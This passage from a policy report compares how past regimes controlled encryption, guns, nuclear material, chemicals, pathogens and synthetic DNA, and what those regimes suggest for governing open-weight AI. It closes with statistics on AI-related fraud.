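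Bans cover only the most dangerous versions, such as new machine guns and, under a 2018 American law, civilian drones that carry weapons. These bans depend on a clear difference between the ordinary object and the prohibited one, but owners can now convert one into the other at home by adding a small part to a pistol or a grenade to a drone. Police can still arrest someone who makes a prohibited weapon, but the ban no longer keeps the capability scarce.

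## Cryptography: rules for something anyone can copy

Until 1996, the US government controlled the export of encryption software under the same rules as tanks and missiles. But unlike a gun or a drone, which someone has to make and ship, encryption software is a set of instructions that people can copy for free.

*Encryption* scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure and a *key*, a secret number that works like a password. Anyone with the key can unscramble the message, while everyone else has to guess the key or find a flaw in the encryption.

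The US government added encryption to its Munitions List in 1954, when most users were armies, navies and spies. The Allies had read many of Germany's coded messages during the Second World War, and American officials wanted to keep the same advantage over later enemies. In the 1990s a State Department official told a court that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications. But the same products could also protect hospital records, and by then banks were using encryption for transfers and online shops were starting to need it for card numbers.

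Encryption causes harm indirectly, when police fail to prevent or solve crimes because they can't read the evidence. Most of this harm is spread across many crimes, but police might also miss the planning of a very large attack.

### How the United States limited exports

American officials controlled the strength of exported encryption mainly through key length. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that number. A computer that tests a million keys a second needs less than 13 days to try every 40-bit key, but about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key. A short key could therefore stop a casual thief while leaving the message readable to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

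| From | What companies could export fairly easily | Possible keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit keys, after a quick review | 1.1 trillion |
| End of 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to add a way in for investigators by the end of 1998 | 72,000 trillion |
| 1998–99 | 56-bit keys without that promise | 72,000 trillion |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length in retail products, after a review | No limit |

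Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, produced a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Most Americans ended up using the weak version too, because the strong one was too much trouble to get. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the weak version in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

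The programmer Phil Zimmermann had already given the public much stronger encryption in 1991, when he released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The later US rules required a licence to export encryption code electronically but not in printed books. In 1997 PGP's supporters printed the code of a new version in books totalling more than 6,000 pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned them and rebuilt the program.

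Export limits were one of two main disputes in what *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls the "crypto wars". The other, according to Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*, was over the NSA's Clipper chip. The Clinton administration announced the chip in 1993 as a way to give telephone users strong encryption while letting the police listen in. Under an arrangement called *key escrow*, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap.

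Every Clipper call carried a block of data that investigators could use to identify the chip and request its key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip verified this block with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then make an encrypted call that the escrowed keys could not unlock. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a telephone that American agencies could tap. Few people outside the government bought one, and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

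### What the courts decided about code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that took up fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, plain-English instructions for it, or his academic paper about it. It exempted the paper only after he sued.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules were therefore a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get government permission before speaking. They violated the First Amendment because officials had unlimited discretion, an application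 referred to the president had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow and that much software is surely not expressive. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, since most people who want the code want to use it rather than discuss it.

The ruling no longer stands. *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999) withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules a few months later.

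Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials cleared a printed chapter of his textbook but told him that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled code. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) explained that the government could still restrict code if it showed that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce that harm directly and materially. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met this test. Its holding on source code remains binding in the four states the court covers.

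Two later rulings give governments more room to restrict code. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech, but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did. That decision also still stands. In February 2026 the Third Circuit considered a New Jersey law against giving unlicensed residents files for 3D-printing guns. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas, and a court should consider who is communicating with whom and for what purpose. The publisher lost because it didn't explain in its complaint what its files did or expressed. Krause added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically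 unconstitutional.

The Third Circuit's ruling is in force, but the publisher has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review it. Defense Distributed (2026) argues that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, and the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision at the start of December.

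### Why the controls failed

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a review. It also let programmers publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Some licensing rules remain, including for military encryption, but the government stopped trying to keep strong encryption from the general public abroad.

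The rules were already hard to enforce because of copying, and the availability of foreign products made them less useful. In 1999 a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A foreign buyer who couldn't get strong encryption from an American company could buy it elsewhere. In 2000 the US government chose a design by two Belgians as the new encryption standard for its own use.

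Commercial need probably did more than the courts to end the controls. Online shops and banks wanted customers to trust them with card numbers, and American software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, credit a combination of court rulings and executive action. The lawsuits clearly put pressure on the government, but no appellate decision in force had required the change. The Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion by the time the rules changed, and the Sixth Circuit ruled three months afterwards.

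The controls probably kept a great deal of ordinary traffic readable to the NSA for longer, because PGP was difficult to use and the weak browser was the default for years. But the people who put up with PGP were those with the strongest reasons, good or bad, to hide something. A rule that mostly affects people who accept the default settings does little against a careful terrorist or a foreign army.

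### Weak ciphers that outlasted the rules

Websites had to support the weak export ciphers so that foreign browsers could connect, and many never removed them. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that used these old ciphers against modern browsers. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for example on a shared wireless network, and changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit public key, the longest the old rules had allowed for this kind of encryption. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the key even though they had requested stronger encryption.

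This kind of key, known as an RSA key, is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the matching private key. By 2015, finding the primes for a 512-bit key took less than eight hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many websites each reused one such key for long periods, so an attacker who had broken it could read or alter one visitor's connection after another. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable at first.

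Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. It affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. After a week of preparatory computing, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. Browser makers fixed both flaws, and nobody has publicly tied either one to a theft. Still, a rule meant to help American spies read foreign messages had left Americans open to attack 15 years after the government dropped it.

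### What encryption costs investigators

The police do lose evidence to encryption. In November 2016 the Manhattan district attorney's office reported that over two years it had seized 423 Apple devices it could not open. The FBI claimed it had failed to open 7,775 devices in 2017, but later admitted it had counted some more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Even with a correct count, we would know little about how many cases failed, since investigators may have other evidence and some of the devices may hold nothing useful.

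Individual cases show more clearly how delay can do harm. After a Saudi trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019, the FBI needed about four months to get into his iPhones. It learned from them that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. If accomplices had been preparing a second attack, the information might have come too late.

The problem is larger when messages are *end-to-end encrypted*, meaning only the sender and recipient hold the keys. The company that runs the service can't read them for the police or scan them for images of child abuse. Meta began encrypting Messenger chats this way by default in December 2023. Reports to America's clearing house for child sexual exploitation then fell from 36 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new way of combining duplicate reports, but the clearing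 house still counted about 7 million fewer incidents. The abuse itself probably didn't fall by that much.

Police can sometimes get around encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with organised criminals, and by 2023 Europol had counted 6,558 arrests as a result. Hacking takes time and skill, so it is better suited to investigating large criminal networks than thousands of small cases. The same requirements make it harder for a government to spy on everyone this way.

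### Britain and Europe ask for access again

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue "technical capability notices". Schneier (2026), in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*, quotes a description of these notices as secret orders that can require technology companies to change their services to help investigators. One notice concerned Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a customer's online storage on the customer's devices. Apple withdrew the setting from British users in February 2025.

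For almost two years the government refused to confirm that the notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, rejected that policy and confirmed the notice's existence. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Alexander Martin (2026) expects a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

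A government spokesperson told Alexander Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different." The comparison is fair about the right to search, but police can enter one house without weakening the locks on every other house. A company that keeps a way into encrypted storage creates a target for thieves and foreign spies. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

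The notice has also had limited reach. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), customers outside Britain could still turn on the setting in November 2026. British users have lost some protection, but criminals abroad can still use the setting and criminals in Britain can switch to other software.

The European Union (EU) has moved more slowly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to detect child abuse material, even in encrypted chats. After years of disagreement, the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position in November 2025. The Commission has kept looking for other ways to access encrypted data. In its 2025 plan for lawful access to data, it promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026 and better decryption tools for Europol from 2030.

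### How far the comparison with open-weight AI holds

Campaigners for open-weight AI often cite the crypto wars as a warning, and the comparison holds for both copying and foreign supply. People can share a model's published weights as they shared PGP, and no government can recall them. If one country forbids its companies to publish weights, developers elsewhere can still publish theirs, as Chinese companies already do.

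A copied AI model is harder to run than copied encryption software, though. Encryption software runs on any phone, while the largest open models need several expensive processors. The price would stop some individuals, but not a company or a well-funded criminal group, and anyone can rent the processors by the hour.

Both technologies are also useful to a great many honest people, so restrictions do harm even when they work, as the weak browser shows most clearly. If hospitals and small companies could use only weaker models to find flaws in their software, while attackers had stronger ones, they would be much like the people with 40-bit keys. A model that lacks only knowledge of how to make pathogens is different, because few of its users would ever need that knowledge.

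The analogy between encryption and AI is weakest in how each could contribute to harm. In a risk chain like Sandberg and Nelson's, encryption mainly helps an attacker with one step, avoiding detection. A terrorist with perfect encryption still has to know how to build the weapon. An AI model could help with that step and several others, and the earlier calculation showed that some help with several steps can raise weak actors' chances far more than complete help with one. Society's experience with strong encryption is therefore much less reassuring about tools that could make people more capable than about tools that hide them.

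The speech cases don't apply neatly to model weights either. Fletcher relied on people's ability to read source code, but nobody can read an argument in billions of numerical weights. Under Krause's test, weights published so that people can run a model look largely functional. A researcher who shares them so that colleagues can study how the model works would have a better claim to protection. Even if a court found that the First Amendment covered the weights, the government could defend a restriction with evidence of real harm, as in *Junger*. A licensing system would also be easier to defend than the one in *Bernstein* if it had clear criteria, firm deadlines and prompt court review.

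Governments can also influence AI development by controlling hardware, an option they never had with encryption. Bernstein could write Snuffle on an ordinary computer, so officials had no scarce material or machine to watch. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, that rivals can match the best models within months, and that resilience is therefore the better investment. Their point about rivals is strong, but a government that controls the chips can still influence who trains the most capable models and how soon others catch up, provided it acts before the developer publishes the weights.

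## Nuclear material, chemicals and pathogens: rules built on scarce inputs

Plutonium can't be copied the way volunteers copied PGP, because it has to be made in a reactor and then separated from the spent fuel in a large, heavily shielded plant. Governments that want to prevent even one nuclear attack therefore look for a *chokepoint*, a scarce material, machine, service or supplier that a harmful project needs and that officials can monitor or cut off. They record everything that goes through it and send inspectors to check. They have tried the same approach with chemical weapons, bomb ingredients and pathogens, with less success where the inputs are easier to get.

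### The nuclear bargain and its bookkeeping

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but agreed to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

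The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them. Its inspections are also called "safeguards", but they are unrelated to the safeguards on AI models. EU countries also accept checks by Euratom, the European nuclear agency, and Argentina and Brazil inspect each other, according to the disarmament site Hiroshima for Peace.

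The inspections start with accounting. A plant's operator calculates how much material should be there by adding what arrived to the opening stock and subtracting what left. The operator then measures what is there, and the difference between the two amounts is the *material unaccounted for*. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 50, it should have 90. If it has only 82, inspectors need to find out what happened to the other 8.

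The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is eight kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of this size within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for ordinary reactor fuel.

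These deadlines depend on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's assumption that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested the rest of the device. That assumption is suitably pessimistic, but the IAEA estimates that converting material already in metal form would take only days, so even a monthly check could come too late.

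Accounting also works less well at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so accounting would not reveal the loss of 8 kilograms. In 2003 Japan disclosed that 206 kilograms of plutonium had gone unaccounted for at its Tokai plant over about 25 years. Officials later attributed most of the gap to plutonium in waste and radioactive decay. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and measurements taken while a plant is running.

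A more basic weakness of the bookkeeping was that for decades inspectors mostly checked only the material a state had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as the end of one of the main stages in the inspection system's development. Under an "Additional Protocol" agreed in 1997, inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples that may reveal undeclared work. In a speech from about 2021, the IAEA counted 136 states with such a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

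### How the Khan network got round the inspectors

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a supplier to a European uranium enrichment company. He took home designs for the company's centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. He later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network had parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. It collapsed after Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003.

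Inspectors who count uranium and plutonium could not have caught most of this trade, because Khan was selling machines and knowledge. Export licensing failed to stop it. The main industrial countries had agreed on lists of sensitive equipment, but Khan bought from companies that evaded the lists and manufactured in countries that hadn't adopted them. In April 2004, the United Nations Security Council required every state to pass and enforce laws against such trade. Pakistan pardoned Khan and never let foreign investigators question him directly.

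### Five grades of radioactive source

Hospitals, factories and oil companies use thousands of radioactive sources that can't produce a nuclear explosion. The main fear is a "dirty bomb", which would scatter radioactive material with an ordinary explosive. Such a bomb would probably kill few people through radiation, but cleaning up a city centre could be very expensive. The IAEA grades these sources by how badly they could injure someone and recommends stricter security for the more dangerous ones.

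| Category | Possible harm from an unshielded source | Aim of the security measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death after minutes to an hour of close exposure | Prevent theft |
| 2 | Death after hours to days | Make theft as unlikely as possible |
| 3 | Permanent injury | Make theft less likely |
| 4 | Temporary injury, though this is unlikely | Ordinary safe management |
| 5 | No lasting injury | Ordinary safe management |

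States that follow the IAEA's code of conduct keep a national register of radioactive sources in the two most dangerous categories and check that a foreign buyer has permission before exporting one. Most countries let anyone buy a smoke detector containing a speck of radioactive material.

A system that grades each item separately can miss a buyer who collects several. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had set up fake companies and applied for licences to buy Category 3 material. Two of the three applications failed, but the third succeeded, and the investigators used that licence to get two suppliers to agree to sales that together would have reached Category 2. The licensing officials had not checked the company carefully enough, and the suppliers could not know about each other's orders.

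### Chemical weapons and a civilian industry

The chemical industry makes many of its products from substances that could also go into a weapon, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, couldn't ban them outright. It bans the weapons and sorts the main chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. The threshold for declaring production is lower for chemicals with fewer peaceful uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives the declarations from governments and inspects the plants.

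| Group | Chemicals | Yearly amount above which a plant must be declared |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and close precursors with almost no peaceful use | Nearly any amount, and no country may hold more than 1 tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Precursors with limited commercial use | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large volumes | 30 tonnes |
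| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Most of the rest of the industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types |

In a normal year, the OPCW inspects about 240 of the nearly 5,000 industrial sites it can inspect. If it chose them at random, it would visit each site about once every 20 years on average, so it visits the more dangerous kinds of plant more often.

By July 2023, the eight member states that had declared chemical weapons had destroyed all of them, more than 72,000 tonnes, under the OPCW's supervision. This is one of the largest successes of any disarmament treaty, but the total includes only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but secretly kept some. In 2017 its air force killed around 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, a nerve agent. In 2025, after the Syrian government fell, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might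 have been involved in the country's chemical weapons programme. Syria's forces also used chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's schedules because too many waterworks and factories need it.

Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan had no specific law against making nerve agents. The sect bought chemicals and equipment through its own companies, which looked like ordinary businesses. Its members had already killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, and later that year the police found traces of the chemical near the sect's compound. Investigators were wary of confronting a registered religious organisation, and the attack came two days before their planned raid.

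Policing therefore failed more clearly than chemical control did. Declarations would have helped only if the sect had declared its own factory or a supplier had reported the purchases. Even with trained scientists and a great deal of money, Aum is not known to have made anyone ill in its attempts at biological attacks.

### Explosives precursors: free below a limit, licensed above it

Some ingredients for home-made bombs are in hair bleach, drain cleaner and garden fertiliser. A typical bomb might kill a few people or a few dozen, and millions of households use the ingredients innocently, so neither a ban nor an open market makes sense. EU rules in force since February 2021 instead limit their concentration.

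Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide, for example, at concentrations up to 12 percent, which is enough for common household uses. Between 12 and 35 percent, a member of the public needs a licence, which some member states don't offer. Above 35 percent, only businesses and other professional users can buy it. For several other chemicals, no licence is available to the public, so they can't buy them above the lower limit.

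Licence applicants must show a genuine need, and officials consider whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store the chemical and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours, including purchases of some chemicals that anyone may buy. They must also ask professional customers about their trade and keep the answers for 18 months.

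Like the American handgun permit, these rules require a check on the buyer, but they apply only to the more dangerous versions of a product, so they don't burden most people. The obvious weak point is the exemption for professionals, which depends on telling real businesses from false ones. The terrorist who killed eight people with a car bomb in Oslo in 2011 had registered a farm, which gave him a plausible reason to order large amounts of fertiliser. Norway's security service had received a customs tip about another of his purchases but didn't follow it up in time.

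A rule that stops only half of would-be bombers is still well worth having for a weapon of this size, but the same failure rate would be a disaster for a weapon that could kill a million people.

### Vetting the people who work with pathogens

Pathogens are harder to count than plutonium because they multiply. A scientist could take a trace of bacteria from a laboratory and grow more elsewhere, and the stock in the freezer would look unchanged. American rules have therefore come to focus on the people who handle pathogens, and the changes usually came after something went wrong.

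In 1995, an Ohio man with no legitimate need for plague bacteria used a false letterhead to order some by post. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because owning the bacteria was legal. Congress responded by controlling transfers between laboratories. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax for years at an army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, staff vetting failed, and controls on transfers were irrelevant because he already had authorised access. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded in 2011 that his medical history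 should have kept him from getting a security clearance, but nobody had put the warning signs together.

Any American organisation that holds one of the listed pathogens or toxins must now register with the Federal Select Agent Program, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Since 2012, laboratories must also keep assessing the staff who handle the most dangerous agents. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, notes that the programme also covers private laboratories, whereas most other American oversight of biological research applies only to federally funded work. Britain has similar rules for its own list. Police advise laboratories that hold the listed pathogens on security, and can require the names of everyone with access.

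A list cannot cover an organism that nobody has made yet. For research that it funds, the US government moved further from lists on 28 July 2026, when it adopted a policy that judges experiments by their possible consequences. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reports that it restricts two kinds of work, dangerous gain-of-function research and certain research abroad. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily.)

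### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratory vetting assumes that a person gets a pathogen from someone who already has it. That stopped being the only route in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemically made DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces DNA screening back to that experiment. Most researchers who need long pieces of DNA send the sequence to a company that makes and ships the molecule, so the company is a natural place to control access.

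A company screens an order by using software to compare it with known sequences from dangerous organisms and having staff examine any match. It also checks that the customer is a real researcher with a reason to want the material. For years, this was voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) recounts how a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 from a company that hadn't checked him properly. By 2024, the large suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

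The United States tightened its rules considerably on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. Until now, suppliers largely checked their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify the screening systems, and the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

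The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. Apart from limited offline use, a new machine must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. But this requirement doesn't apply to machines already in laboratories, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University complained in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those machines.

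| | Who must screen | Status in early December 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Issued, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers can lose federal funding for up to five years |
| European Union | Every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | Up to 5 percent of worldwide yearly revenue |
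| United Kingdom | Nobody, though guidance addresses all suppliers and users | Guidance since October 2024 | None |

The British government may go further. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a legal duty to screen, possibly by amending existing laws. The American policy has a large gap because it doesn't cover purchases made with private money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation of this kind, partly because firms that pay for screening now compete with firms that don't.

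### How well screening works

In the most worrying test so far, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused a pandemic that killed at least 50 million people. The team ran the test in 2023 with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 of the suppliers sent the pieces. No single piece could make anyone ill, but the result suggests that many companies' screening mainly caught customers who didn't disguise their orders.

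People can also use AI to redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that screening tools had missed many such redesigns. The team worked with the tools' makers on a fix before publishing. Afterwards, the tools caught about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to work, though nobody made the proteins to test them.

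*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even that would be too weak if suppliers didn't report the orders they refused. A buyer who tried ten suppliers, each with a 90 percent chance of catching the order, would have a 65 percent chance of getting it past at least one. If every supplier reports what it catches, the first attempt has a 90 percent chance of alerting the authorities. Reporting rules may therefore matter as much as screening software.

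The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, whom 王 quotes as welcoming the American policy overall, warns that someone could split a dangerous order among several suppliers so that none of them sees enough to be suspicious. Reporting is also the best answer to this objection, because only a body that receives information from all the suppliers could spot the pattern.

Screening appears to cost little. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and notes that suppliers can use free software. The benefit figure is very uncertain because it depends on the chance of a kind of attack that has never happened. But a cheap measure can be worthwhile even if it prevents few pandemics.

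### When a chokepoint works

The most important condition is a scarce physical input that a project can't do without, such as fissile material for a bomb. In biology, information is increasingly a greater worry than materials, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). Synthetic DNA is still a physical product, but Gronvall points out that there are other ways to alter an organism. Closing one route stops an attacker only if the alternatives are much harder, which is also why the hardest step matters most in the risk chain model. In AI, the chips used to train a frontier model fit the description of a scarce physical input far better than the finished weights do.

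Regulators also need suppliers to be few enough to supervise. Four companies enrich most of the world's uranium for power stations, while many more sell synthetic DNA, in dozens of countries. One large market can partly make up for the number of suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign companies that want their business have a reason to screen orders. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, say they follow an industry screening standard, although China has no national rule. Benchtop DNA synthesizers threaten this arrangement because everyone who owns one becomes a potential supplier.

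Inspections work only if inspectors have some chance of detecting the activity. Uranium enrichment leaves traces that swabs can pick up years later. Biological weapons work can fit into an ordinary building and look like vaccine research. The Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons in 1975 but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments understood the scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

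Detection achieves little if no government is willing to act on it. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, but more than a decade of negotiations and sanctions failed to stop the country from testing a bomb in 2006. Military force has limits too. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, when Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or roughly ten significant quantities. Iran then restricted inspections, and by November of that year the IAEA could no longer say where the material was.

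## What AI misuse looks like so far: fraud, hacking and biology

Governments regulated guns, nuclear material and pathogens mostly after people had used them to kill. AI misuse has a much shorter history, and the evidence about it is uneven. Fraud victims already file tens of thousands of complaints a year that mention AI. Researchers can draw on real attacks as well as tests to study hacking with AI, but they have only test results for biological weapons.

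### Fraud, and how much of it goes unreported

Scammers can use AI to write fluent messages in any language, hold many conversations at once, or make *deepfakes*, which are false images, recordings or videos of real people. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints about online crime, people reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. The FBI linked 22,364 of about a million complaints (about 2 percent) to AI, with losses of $893 million (about 4 percent of the total).

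The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly double the average for all complaints. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and they are expensive with or without AI, at nearly $120,000 per complaint. The higher average therefore doesn't mean that AI doubles what a swindler can take from each victim. Older people lost $352 million of the AI-related total, or 39 percent, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That is close to the 37 percent of all losses reported to the FBI that people over 60 suffered, so there is little evidence that AI has shifted fraud towards them.

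The count of AI-related fraud is unreliable because it depends on what victims noticed. The FBI told The Register, in a statement quoted by Shadow AI Watch, that it identifies AI-related complaints from victims' accounts and the keywords they use, and that the true number could be higher. Victims may later learn that a voice was cloned, but they can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a well-phrased email.

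Most victims of any kind of fraud also never report it. Some are ashamed, some don't realise what happened, and others see no chance of getting the money back. Three American estimates for 2024 show how much underreporting matters. The first is from the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026). The other two are from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, as reported in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* and ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

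| Losses in 2024 | Reported | Estimated true total |
|---|---|---|
| Online scams and crimes | $16.6 billion | At least $119 billion |
| Consumer fraud | $12.5 billion | Up to $195.9 billion |
| Fraud against people aged 60 and over | $2.4 billion | $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion |

If AI played a part in 4 percent of the $119 billion as well, people would be losing about $5 billion a year to AI-related fraud. But nobody knows whether the victims who complain are typical, and the highest estimate for older people is eight times the lowest, which is too wide a range to support a precise figure for AI.

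It is also unclear how much of the recent growth AI caused. Reported losses rose by $4.3 billion in 2025, and the AI-related complaints would account for only a fifth of that rise even if all of those frauds depended on AI. The undetected cases could make the share much larger.

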